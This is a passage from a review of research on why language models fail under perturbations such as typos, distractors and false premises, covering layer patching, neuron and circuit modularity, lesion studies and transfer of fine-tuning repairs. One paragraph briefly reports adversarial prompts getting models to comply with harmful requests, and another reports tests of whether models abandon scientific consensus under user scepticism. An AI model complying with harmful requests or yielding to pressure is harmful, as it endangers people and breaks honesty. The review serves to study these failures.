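The layer that seems responsible for a model's failure can differ depending on how responsibility is measured. Labiosa and colleagues measured how far perturbations move each layer's values, how often restoring a layer corrects the answer, and how much accuracy on perturbed problems changes when they train a small adapter on a group of layers. The models below are the two that passed their patching control.

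| | Llama-3-8B | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Values move most | Late layers | Early layers |
| Restoring a layer helps most | Layer 1, with some benefit up to layer 8 | Layers 1 to 8 |
| Worst place for an adapter | Layers 5 to 9 (−6.4 points) | Early-middle layers (−5.3 points) |
| Best place for an adapter | Layers 27 to 31 (+1.1 points) | Layers 27 to 31 (+0.2 points) |

In both models, the layers where values moved most tended to be those where restoration helped least, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. This makes sense for Llama-3, because an early patch corrects the input to nearly every later layer and so can prevent damage from building up. The negative correlation is harder to understand for Phi-3.5, where Labiosa and colleagues describe both movement and recovery as greatest in the early layers. They also estimate that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three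 to five independent observations, because neighbouring layers behave alike.

The adapters, which were tested with the longer output limit, compensated for little of the damage and hardly improved accuracy even at the best positions. Labiosa and colleagues explain that patching inserts exactly the right values for one question, whereas an adapter has to learn a correction and apply it to every question, including undamaged ones. An early adapter also changes the input to all later layers. Adapters may therefore work best in the last layers mainly because they can do the least harm there.

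To show that typos and false premises affect different layers, researchers have to use the same measure for both. Suppose typos change activations most in early layers, but restoring late-layer activations best corrects false-premise failures. The difference could come from the measures rather than the perturbations.

Labiosa and colleagues did find one difference between kinds of perturbation. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, the disturbance from typos, scanning errors, speech-like errors and changes of spacing or capitalisation was 0–5% smaller at the last layer than at the first. The disturbance from homophones, such as "there" for "their", shrank by about 35–40%. A homophone replaces one familiar word with another, so it may avoid the rare tokens that misspellings create. The researchers also altered homophones word by word and the other types character by character, so the perturbations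 may have differed in strength. All three models show the same contrast, so it wouldn't by itself change how the models rank from one subtype to another.

### Six perturbations and several measures

The choice of measure also affects which perturbation seems most harmful. *How Perturbations Propagate* altered 300 passages from Wikipedia in six ways and gave them to four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. The table gives results for the smallest GPT-2 at a perturbation rate of 30%. The first measure scores how much the perturbation changes the text the model generates, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The second, negative log-likelihood, rises as the model assigns the text a lower probability. It was 3.9 without perturbation.

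| Perturbation | Change in generated text | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.2 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.2 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.6 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.4 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.4 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.0 |

Random characters are the most disruptive by the first measure and random tokens by the second. The ranking also depends on the perturbation rate. At 5%, random characters raised the second measure to 6.1, while random tokens raised it to 4.8. Character and token rates are hard to compare because replacing 30% of characters damages most words, while replacing 30% of tokens leaves most words intact.

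Random characters and typos changed GPT-2's internal states most, and shuffling changed them comparatively little. But misspellings usually change the number of tokens, so some of the measured difference comes from comparing tokens that don't correspond. For the same reason, the study used patching only for random tokens and shuffling, which keep the number of tokens fixed. This seriously limits what the study can show about typos and false premises, because both usually misalign the tokens with the original.

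The patching results hint at a shared component. Each layer's attention part is made up of units called heads, and GPT-2 has 144 in total. *How Perturbations Propagate* restored the clean output of one head at a time. Recovery correlated with how strongly a head tends to promote the tokens it attends to, at 0.74 under random tokens and 0.60 under shuffling. The correlations remained positive, at 0.73 and 0.51, after adjusting for each head's layer and the size of its weights. This adjustment matters because an influential head might help after any kind of damage.

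These correlations concern a type of head, so the two perturbations could still depend on different heads of that type. Comparing the two sets of 144 recovery values directly would show whether the same heads matter for both. It would support the component claim if some heads helped a lot after shuffling but not after random tokens, and others did the reverse.

### Aiming at one step of reasoning

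Ding, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*, came closer to comparing subtypes inside one model. They divided reasoning into seven functions: taking in the premises, recalling facts, combining steps, calculating, following rules, committing to an answer and checking it. For each function they trained a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal values how active the function is. They then wrote perturbations to disrupt particular functions. For example, they used incorrect working to disrupt calculation, and they disrupted checking by telling the model not to reflect. They tested three Qwen2.5 models on 500 questions each, with and without a perturbation.

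If each perturbation mainly disrupted the function it targeted, that function should usually have changed the most. It did in 15.2% to 16.6% of cases, compared with 14.3% by chance. The targeted function was among the three that changed most in 41.8% to 49.8% of cases, compared with 42.9% by chance. Two of the three models were 2.5 and 3.1 standard errors above chance on this looser test, so the perturbations may have been slightly selective.

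This counts against a simple modular picture in which false working disturbs only calculation. But the result may reflect how the probes were trained. Ding and colleagues used rough labels based on the type of task, whether the answer was right, and the position in the response, without human judgements of what the model was doing at each point. A probe for calculation may therefore partly detect mathematics questions. Most of the 500 cases also involved no new failure. The perturbation turned a right answer into a wrong one only 31, 9 and 24 times in the three models.

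The study's main aim was to find out whether adversarial failures disturb the same process as ordinary ones. On ordinary questions, the ratio of checking to commitment averaged 4.2 when models answered correctly and 1.1 when they answered wrongly. The questions came from nine sets, so this difference may partly reflect which tasks were hard. The strongest signals involved calculation and rule-following when perturbed reasoning questions caused failures, and commitment when adversarial prompts got the models to comply with harmful requests.

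Ding and colleagues conclude that the failures have "a shared coordinate system, not a shared single route". They measured every failure with the same seven probes, so the failures would have shared coordinates whether or not they were related. The finding that the routes differ is more informative, but the evidence for it is thin, because each of the strongest signals was the largest of many and one came from only nine failures.

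### The same result for different reasons

Two models can also pass the same test for different internal reasons. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested how models respond when a user doubts established science on climate change, vaccines or evolution. When the user was strongly sceptical, Mistral-7B's answers about climate hardly changed. Qwen2.5-7B softened its tone but kept its position, and used slightly more language that affirmed the consensus. Both models would pass a benchmark that recorded only whether a model abandoned the consensus.

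Cheon then trained probes to detect from a model's internal activations whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. At the best layer, the probe was right 100% of the time for Qwen and 72% for Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. Cheon concludes that Qwen represents the scepticism and is robust to it, while Mistral seems robust because it largely fails to represent the scepticism.

The gap between the probes is too large to be chance, but it doesn't establish this explanation. A probe can miss information that a model stores in another form or at another token. When the user kept pushing back for five turns, Mistral affirmed the consensus more strongly, so it probably encodes scepticism in some form. Qwen weakened the most of the three models, although Cheon expected its kind of robustness to be the more durable. These five-turn tests used only a modest number of questions. A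 successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Cheon tested for this by patching a third model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the result was inconclusive (p = 0.39).

Two models can also share a weakness but behave differently. Suppose a typo disrupts the same attention head in both, but only one has a backup for that head. The model without the backup fails and the other doesn't, so judging by their scores, the typo seems to affect only one of them. Disabling the backup would reveal that both have the same weakness.

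The same is possible for two subtypes within one model. A typo might make the model copy a number wrongly, and a distractor might make it use an irrelevant number. Both errors could occur because one head stops attending to the number that matters. If so, restoring that head's clean output would correct both. The component claim would then be false for those two subtypes in that model, even if the model scored higher than another model on one subtype and lower on the other.

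## Whether language models have separable parts

Typos and false premises can disrupt different parts of a language model only if it has parts that can fail separately. Most research on such parts compares different tasks, such as grammar and arithmetic, rather than different kinds of perturbation. This research relies on two main tests.

One test measures how much the components that matter most for two tasks overlap. Researchers list these components for each task, then divide the number that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one. If two lists of 100 components each have 20 in common, the overlap is 20/180, or 11%.

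The other test is damage. Researchers disable the components on one list and measure how well the model does both tasks. These invented results would be a double dissociation within a single model:

| | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing disabled | 90% | 90% |
| Grammar components disabled | 60% | 88% |
| Arithmetic components disabled | 89% | 55% |

Unlike in a comparison of separately trained models, the damage is the only difference between the rows.

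The two tests can disagree. Two tasks might use entirely different components even though one needs the other's output. For example, a model that can't read a question can't do the arithmetic in it. Two tasks might also share components that have backups, so disabling the shared components harms neither task.

The method of disabling components can also mislead researchers. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that setting a component's output to zero can put a model into a state it never normally enters. A few neurons have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even rounding those values can ruin the model's performance. Zeroing a set of neurons that includes some of these might damage the model in general, and a researcher might mistake that damage for evidence of a language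 module.

### Four domains in six large models

The clearest evidence for separable parts comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. People use different brain networks for language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people. The study looked for the same four divisions in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks. Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, the researchers estimated

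importance = (activation on one problem − activation on the other) × (effect of a small change in activation on the answer)

A neuron ranks highly only if it both responds to the difference between the problems and influences the answer. The top 0.1% of neurons were selected for each task, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

The average overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. A clustering program that used only the overlaps sorted the tasks into groups close to the four domains. But the separation isn't complete, because tasks from different domains still share many more neurons than two random lists of this size, which would overlap by about 0.05%.

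For the damage test, they altered one task's top neurons while the model worked on a different task.

| Neurons altered | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Across all pairs of tasks, the drop averaged 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points between domains. Formal reasoning has the most influence on the within-domain average because it supplies 20 of the 46 tasks and about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers that average to 19.1 points, which is still a large effect. For social reasoning, the difference between the within-domain and between-domain drops was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

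The experiment altered the chosen neurons by giving them the values they would have had on a paired problem. While the model worked on 86 + 15, for example, the neurons took their values for 86 + 16. This keeps the model in a natural state, but like other forms of patching, it misses any neuron whose value is about the same for both problems, even if arithmetic and physical reasoning both depend on that neuron.

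Han, Andreas and colleagues also set neurons to zero or to their average value in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The pattern held, but the effects were much smaller. Setting formal-reasoning neurons to their average value lowered scores by 8.0 points within the domain and 0.6 outside it. For physical-reasoning neurons, the drops were 1.8 and 0.6 points.

The separation also weakens as the lists get longer. When the lists contained the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. In Qwen2.5-32B, altering the neurons on the longer lists lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points between them. These models seem to have small groups of specialised neurons among many others that contribute to several kinds of task.

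Tasks in the same domain also have similar wording, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. To check whether this explained the overlap, the researchers repeated the analysis on the smallest GPT-2. It answered both problems correctly in 77% of language pairs but only 3% to 9% of reasoning pairs. Guessing would give 25%, but GPT-2 scored lower on reasoning because it usually gave the same answer to both problems. Same-domain overlap in GPT-2 was 2.7 times cross-domain overlap, or 1.6 times without the language tasks. The ratio ranged from 3.5 to 5.9 in the large models, so similar wording alone doesn't explain the full pattern.

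This comparison has weaknesses. GPT-2 is so small that its top 0.1% contains only about 37 neurons, which makes the overlaps noisy. The importance formula also has little to detect when a model hardly reacts to the difference between two problems. A more direct check adjusted for how similar the prompts were. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons, but the remaining effect was only about a third as large with a measure of whole-sentence meaning as with three simpler measures.

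### Grammar circuits with little in common

Hanna and colleagues found much less evidence of a language module. They looked for *circuits*, which are small sets of connections between a model's attention heads and MLPs that are enough to perform a task. To test a possible circuit, they replaced the signals on every connection outside it with signals from a corrupted question, then calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted model's score) / (full model's score − corrupted model's score)

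A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. For each task, the circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. This procedure finds a set of connections that can do most of the task without the others, whereas disabling neurons shows which ones a model needs for the task.

One study compared five tasks on the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five on its use, such as naming capital cities or remembering which object is in which box. Across five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the median overlap was 0.15 between the circuits for two form tasks and 0.11 between the circuits for a form task and a use task. If the models had one language module, the form circuits should have overlapped much more.

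Differences in circuit size may hide some of the similarity between circuits. The circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average, while the circuit for a task about coloured objects contained 3.00%. Even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one, their overlap would be only 0.24.

Hanna and colleagues therefore also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Form circuits did better on other form tasks than on use tasks, and use circuits did better on other use tasks. By this measure, form and use do look partly separate. Circuits with few connections in common can apparently still perform each other's tasks to some extent, perhaps because the connections they share are especially important.

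The two studies differ most on language, where Han, Andreas and colleagues found the sharpest division (9.9% overlap within the domain and 1.0% outside it). They tested much larger models and compared neurons instead of connections. Three of their eight language tasks were also variants of one rule, that "this" goes with "hat" and "these" with "hats", and such similar tasks should share neurons whether or not a language module exists. The number of neurons counted probably matters too. With the top 5% of neurons, same-domain overlap was 1.4 times cross-domain overlap, about the same ratio as 0.15 to 0.11. The studies may therefore differ more in how many components they count than in what they imply about the models.

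### Separate functions in the same neurons

Two functions can also be separable when every neuron contributes to both. Suppose a model stores one quantity, a, for grammar and another, b, for arithmetic. Neuron 1 holds a + b and neuron 2 holds a − b. Disabling either neuron damages both tasks, so testing neurons one at a time reveals no modules. But adding the two values gives 2a, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2b. A researcher who removes the sum and leaves the difference will damage only grammar. Combinations of neurons like these are called *subspaces*.

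In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such combinations at three levels of strictness. The strictest assigns each neuron to one function. The next allows a rotation, as in the example, where the combinations for a and b are at right angles. The loosest also allows combinations at other angles.

The researchers tested small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on two tasks: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They trained some networks with softplus and others with tanh as the function that turns each unit's input into its output. The scores below are higher when removing the part for one task harms that task and spares the other.

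| | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated combinations | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Combinations at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network's neurons show no separate parts for these tasks, but its subspaces show a clear double dissociation. A language model's handling of typos and of false premises could likewise depend on separable subspaces, even if a search found no neurons specific to either.

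The evidence from language models is less direct. Saha and colleagues trained one subspace to place sentences with the same grammatical structure close together, and another to do the same for sentences with the same meaning. They then tested whether each subspace could find matching sentences in new data. In one model, the grammar subspace's relative advantage at finding grammatical matches was 0.33 when the subspaces were limited to individual neurons and 0.94 when they could use combinations of neurons at any angle. The same change raised the meaning subspace's advantage at its own task from 0.16 to 0.66.

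This shows that information about grammar and meaning is separable, but not that the model uses it separately. Saha and colleagues removed subspaces from the recurrent networks and measured what the networks could no longer do, but they did not do this with a language model. They suggest this kind of behavioural test as a next step. The test is especially important here because a method that can combine neurons in many ways is more likely to find a division that the model does not use.

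### Direction and length

Another claimed double dissociation is between the direction and length of a model's internal states. Each state is a list of numbers for one token, which can be pictured as an arrow. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) changed either the direction or the length of these arrows in eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small language model. To make the comparison fair, they moved the arrow's tip the same distance in both cases. The table shows the results for a medium-sized change.

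| | Increase in loss on Wikipedia text | Accuracy on subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 89.5% |
| Length changed | 0.70 | 69.1% |
| Direction changed | 3.76 | 87.9% |

Changing the direction harmed general prediction more, while changing the length harmed grammar more. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and length have partly different functions.

However, the two columns measure different things. Loss depends on the probability the model gives the actual next token, while agreement accuracy depends only on which of two sentences the model gives a higher probability. Suppose that after "The dogs", a model gives "run" a probability of 20% and "runs" 5%. If a disturbance cuts both to a hundredth of those values, the loss on "run" rises by 4.6, but the correct verb is still more likely. If another disturbance changes them to 11% and 12%, the loss rises by only 0.6,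 but the wrong verb is now more likely. Both disturbances affect the same grammatical prediction, so a crossover between these measures doesn't require two functions.

If more damage always means higher loss and lower accuracy, a single amount of damage still cannot explain the crossover, in which each change looked worse by one measure. But to connect this result to grammar and general prediction, the study would need to measure both in the same way, for instance by reporting the loss on the agreement sentences.

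The changes started equal in size, but by the final layer, changing the direction had moved the internal state 3.2 times as far as changing the length. The study's most striking figure is that direction changes raised loss 42.9 times as much as length changes did. That figure comes from changes one-fifth the size of those in the table, and the agreement results don't cover changes that small.

The repair experiments are better evidence of different routes because they measure damage by loss throughout. Restoring the original attention patterns reversed 28.4% of the damage from direction changes and 15.2% from length changes. Restoring the outputs of the normalisation steps, which rescale the internal values, reversed 13.7% and 29.9% respectively. The routes overlap, and most of the damage remained in every case. Models with another kind of normalisation showed a different pattern, so the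 result may depend on Pythia's design.

### Language models with simulated aphasia

*Aphasia* is a loss of language ability, usually caused by a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia tend to speak in short, ungrammatical fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Several studies have tried to reproduce these patterns by damaging language models.

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) damaged 2% of the units in two models, then asked "How are you today?" The models gave minimal or repetitive answers when the damaged units were associated with Broca's aphasia, and off-topic or nearly empty statements when they were associated with Wernicke's aphasia. After random damage of the same size, the models still answered sensibly, so the amount of damage can't explain the difference. However, this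 is only an illustration from one prompt.

In a larger study, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. They then disabled a model's attention heads one at a time and ranked them by how much the resulting text resembled a chosen type of aphasia. They disabled the top-ranked heads together until the classifier gave that type a probability above 50%, then restored any heads they didn't need to disable. The procedure passed the 50% threshold in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and aphasia type.

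The search continued until it produced the target deficit, which makes this success rate less impressive. The result shows that disabling some heads can make a model sound like a person with Broca's aphasia, but not that those heads form a part with its own function. The heads disabled to mimic different types of aphasia also overlapped considerably, and the effects depended on the kinds of speech in the classifier's training data.

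Another possibility is that damage anywhere in a model produces the same errors in the same order as the damage gets worse. A slightly damaged model might call a cat a dog, and a severely damaged one might produce nonsense or nothing at all. Two damaged models could then make different errors just because one is more severely damaged. This would correspond to the shared-difficulty explanation.

Some results fit this account and others seem not to. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that errors of meaning appear at moderate damage, before invented words and failures to respond, but also that different regions of the model produce each type of error. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) found that errors of meaning were most common after damage to the middle layers. The middle layers might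 specialise in meaning, or damage to them might only have a moderate effect.

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added noise to one layer at a time in LLaVA, a model that can name pictures, and measured how evenly it then spread probability over possible words. This evenness averaged 0.27 for correct answers, 0.39 for errors of meaning and 0.83 for unrecognisable invented words. As evenness increased, the types of error appeared in the same order whether the noise was in early, middle or late layers. The choice of layer affected how much the noise changed the evenness, but not which errors occurred at a given level of evenness.

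Damage to different layers can therefore produce different mixtures of errors even if all the damage lies on a single scale of severity. But this test is biased towards finding a single scale, because the researchers measured flatness in the same probabilities that determine the model's answer. A model that gives thousands of words almost equal probability will usually produce nonsense, whichever layer was damaged. A stronger test would compare the errors from damage to early and late layers when the model names the same percentage of pictures correctly.

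Yang and colleagues also report a dissociation that varies by layer, but it concerns how closely the model resembles patients. They compared which of 175 pictures led to each type of response in the model and in 88 people with aphasia. The two matched to some extent for six of eight response types, but not for words that sound like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat", or for unrecognisable invented words. The researchers attribute this to the model's lack of any mechanism for assembling speech sounds. The gap was widest around layer 22 of 40, but this doesn't show that different layers support different abilities.

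*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) provides the best evidence against a single scale. It compared symptoms at different depths among severe lesions only. Shortened sentences and missing function words were most common after damage to the earliest layers, while several symptoms related to meaning were spread over the first half of the model. Depth therefore seems to affect the kind of symptom as well as its severity. This evidence comes mostly from the earlier layers, because damage beyond about 70% of the model's depth had almost no effect on any symptom.

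### Domains and perturbations divide questions differently

None of these studies tested whether damage to a model affects its handling of typos, distractors and false premises separately. Evidence that grammar and arithmetic are separable can't answer this question, because perturbation subtypes are defined by what makes a question misleading, not by its subject. An arithmetic problem can contain a misspelling, an irrelevant number or a false assumption, and a model may need its arithmetic neurons for all three versions.

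The pairs of problems in the domain experiments also differ from perturbations. Changing 86 + 15 to 86 + 16 changes the answer, so the importance formula finds neurons that help a model tell the two answers apart. A typo doesn't change the answer, and the neurons it disrupts may be ones that recognise familiar words, which could have nearly identical values for both sums.

Existing results count against the simple idea that typos disrupt only the language neurons while false premises disrupt some other group. Altering the top language neurons lowered accuracy in other domains by less than half a point, whereas swapping letters lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 27.6 points in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The models and tasks were different, but if typos only disrupted those neurons, accuracy on mathematics should have changed little. Either typos also disrupt much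 of the model outside the language neurons, or the neurons that distinguish "key" from "keys" are not the ones a model uses to read a misspelt word.

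## Whether repairing one failure repairs others

The most direct way to test the repair claim is to fix one kind of failure and see whether the others change. A researcher makes several copies of a model and gives each one extra training on a different subtype, while a comparison copy trains on the same number of unaltered questions. Every copy then takes a new test on every subtype. The *transfer* from subtype i to subtype j is

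transfer = (score on j after training on i − comparison copy's score on j) / (score on j after training on j − comparison copy's score on j)

A transfer of 1 means training on i helped with j as much as training on j did. Zero means it didn't help, and a negative number means it made j worse.

If the failures are separate, the gains in percentage points might look like these invented ones:

| Trained on | Typos | Distractors | False premises |
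|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | +20 | +1 | 0 |
| Distractors | 0 | +10 | +1 |
| False premises | −1 | 0 | +15 |

If the failures are shared, they might look like this:

| Trained on | Typos | Distractors | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | +20 | +8 | +12 |
| Distractors | +17 | +10 | +13 |
| False premises | +16 | +9 | +15 |

Transfer from distractors to typos is 0 in the first table and 17/20, or 0.85, in the second. The shared-difficulty explanation predicts the second pattern, because it holds that training can only help by raising the model's ability, which should raise its scores on every subtype. But even complete transfer wouldn't settle the component claim, because later layers might learn to compensate for faults that began in different places.

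### Early results from image classifiers

Researchers first made tables like these for programs that recognise objects in pictures. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) describes networks that were each trained on a single distortion, such as blur or low contrast. Each network outperformed people on its own distortion, but the training helped only slightly with a few other distortions and made performance worse on others. One network, trained on eight kinds of image that did not include a particular type of random noise, recognised 11–14% of objects through that noise, while a network trained on the noise recognised over 70%. Guessing would give about 6%, so the transfer was only about 0.1. The result was similar for two types of noise that look much alike to people, so subtypes that a benchmark's designer considers related may not be related for a model.

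The same experiments show how extra training can look like transfer. Networks trained on two distortions did better than those trained on one, even on some distortions that were not in their training data. But they had also trained for twice as long, and doubling the training time for a network trained only on noise improved its score too.

Transfer also depends on the strength of each perturbation. Almost any network can handle very faint noise, and none can recognize an object that the noise hides, so tests at either extreme reveal little about transfer. Kang, Sun and colleagues therefore trained and tested networks over a wide range of strengths in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019). They used five types of attack, which alter an image in whatever way most misleads the network. Training against strong warping improved accuracy on strongly warped images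 but reduced it under every other type of attack. This result held across the range of strengths, so a poor choice of strengths can't explain it.

Repairing one failure can worsen another even in a model without separate modules. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that a trade-off is unavoidable in a simple classification problem with one especially informative feature. A classifier that relies on this feature can withstand noise, but fails if someone moves the feature to another position. It can withstand the movement by ignoring the positions where the feature might appear, but then it is vulnerable to noise.

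### Inoculation by fine-tuning

To diagnose why language models fail on adversarial benchmarks, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took models that had already learned a task and trained them further on a few altered examples. If a model then did well on both altered and original questions, its earlier training had probably just lacked variety. If neither score changed, they inferred a deeper weakness in that type of model. If accuracy on the original questions fell, the altered and original questions probably differed systematically, such as in how often each answer was correct.

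They tried this with two models on five altered versions of a natural language inference test.

| Alteration | Effect of extra training |
|---|---|
| Adding "and true is true" to the second sentence | Gap nearly closed |
| Adding "and false is not true" to the second sentence | Gap nearly closed |
| Misspelling a word | Little change |
| Adding "and true is true" five times to the first sentence | Little change |
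| Asking about quantities | Gap closed, but accuracy on original questions fell |

For one of the models, 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap on each of the first two alterations. Misspellings remained a problem even for a version of this model that also read words letter by letter. The two kinds of failure responded differently to the same treatment, which is some evidence that they have different causes, but misspellings might just need more examples.

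In this experiment, Liu, Schwartz and Smith tested each treated model only on the originals and on the alteration it had trained on, so the results don't show whether training on one alteration helps with another. The first two alterations would be a good place to look for such transfer. Both add a pointless remark to the same sentence, so a model that learned to ignore one might ignore the other.

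A model may also improve on the failure it was trained to fix by memorising the test's format. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, and Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three simple rules could answer more than 80% of the questions about quantities. One such pattern was that 35% of the questions contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same answer. In a reading test with distractors, training on 400 examples closed over 60% of one model's performance gap, but the distractor was always the last sentence. The model could improve by ignoring that sentence, which would also explain why it did worse on ordinary passages. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) raises a similar concern about overfitting to quirks of the test set.

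A model that memorises the format of its training examples improves only on the trained subtype, which makes failures look more separate than they are. Testing the same subtype in a new format, for example with the distractor moved to the beginning of the passage, controls for this. Transfer should also be measured as a fraction of the gain in the new format. The correct answers in the training examples need to vary too, because a model trained only on false premises may learn to object every time.

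### Repairs that cause other failures

Joshi and He (2021) published much fuller transfer tables in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Their examples had small edits that changed the correct answer, so they tested whether a model noticed a relevant change rather than whether it ignored an irrelevant one. They trained the language model RoBERTa on 700 ordinary inference examples and 700 edited versions of them, and trained a comparison model on a similar number of ordinary examples. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs.

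| Trained on | Replaced words | Inserted words | Replaced phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% |

Training on replaced words raised accuracy on replaced words by 4.5 points but lowered it on inserted words by 6.3. Training on inserted words raised accuracy on inserted words but lowered it on replaced words. The transfer was about −1.5 in one direction and −1.6 in the other, so each repair lowered accuracy on the other subtype by more than direct training raised it. Training on inserted words also lowered accuracy on edits involving negation by 14 points.

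Joshi and He attribute this to the features a model learns to rely on from the examples. If every edit changes a verb, such as "eating" to "drinking", the model may learn to rely on verbs and ignore everything else. It can then miss a change from two children to three, which it might have detected without the extra training.

These results fit neither of the invented tables. A single ability that raises every score cannot explain why one subtype improves while another gets worse. But the repairs weren't separate either, because fixing one failure changed the other. Perhaps the two subtypes draw on the same limited resource, such as the attention the model gives to each part of a sentence.

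The last row of the table shows a problem with the transfer formula. Training on replaced phrases lowered accuracy on replaced phrases by 1.5 points, while training on replaced words lowered it by 5.3. Dividing the second loss by the first gives a transfer of 3.6, which wrongly suggests that the training worked very well. The ratio is only meaningful if training on a subtype clearly improves accuracy on that subtype, so researchers should publish the accuracy scores as well.

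Joshi and He's second experiment used yes-or-no questions about a passage, and its results were closer to a mixture of the two explanations. These are the transfers calculated from their scores:

| Trained on | Replaced words | Negation | Replaced phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Negation | −0.2 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Replaced phrases | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |

Training on replaced words helped considerably with replaced phrases, and vice versa, but there was little transfer between either of these and negation. Failures on replaced words and phrases may share a cause, or the examples may just overlap, since replacing a phrase can amount to replacing a word. The harm was smaller than in the first experiment, possibly because only 7% of the training examples were edited, instead of half.

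Other researchers have found positive transfer between edits that seem unrelated. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) compared edits that change what a question refers to with edits that change what the question asks about it. Training on either kind significantly improved performance on the other. Negative transfer therefore does not always occur, and may depend on the task or on how varied the edits are.

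### How much ordinary training can do

The comparison copy matters because extra training can improve every score, even without perturbations. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 30,000 programming examples and then tested them on 161 problems. They created different versions of the task descriptions by changing characters, replacing or adding words, or rephrasing sentences. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by StarCoderBase-1B, a small model for writing code.

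| Extra training | Unaltered problems | Changed characters | Changed words | Changed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Unaltered examples | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Changed characters | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Changed words | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Changed sentences | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |

Extra training on unaltered examples improves performance on changed characters almost as much as training on changed sentences does. Compared with no extra training, unaltered examples add 12.0 points, changed sentences add 12.9, and changed characters add 13.3. If transfer is calculated by dividing each gain by 13.3, it is 0.97 for changed sentences and 0.90 for unaltered examples.

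Compared with training on unaltered examples, training on changed characters raises the score on its own subtype by only 1.3 points, and training on changed words lowers the score on its own by 1.9. Both differences are smaller than the standard error, which is about 2.8 points for a score near 15% on 161 problems, so there is no clear repair whose transfer could be measured.

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues conclude that training on perturbed problems improves robustness, but they measure robustness by the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses when problems are perturbed. For changed characters, this loss was 33% after ordinary training and 13% after training on changed characters. Most of the improvement comes from the model's lower accuracy on unaltered problems. If that accuracy had stayed at 21.3%, its level after ordinary training, the loss would still have been 27%. Across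 the six models they tested, average accuracy on a mixture of perturbations rose from 6.2% to 26.3% with ordinary training and to 26.8% with perturbed training.

### Repairs that change a habit

A broad gain can also come from a change in how a model tends to respond, and comparing the model with a copy trained on ordinary questions won't rule this out. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) trains a model to reason the same way whether or not its prompt contains something that could bias it. Training against one bias reduced biased reasoning on eight others. A changed response tendency could explain this transfer, but the paper leaves the reason for future work.

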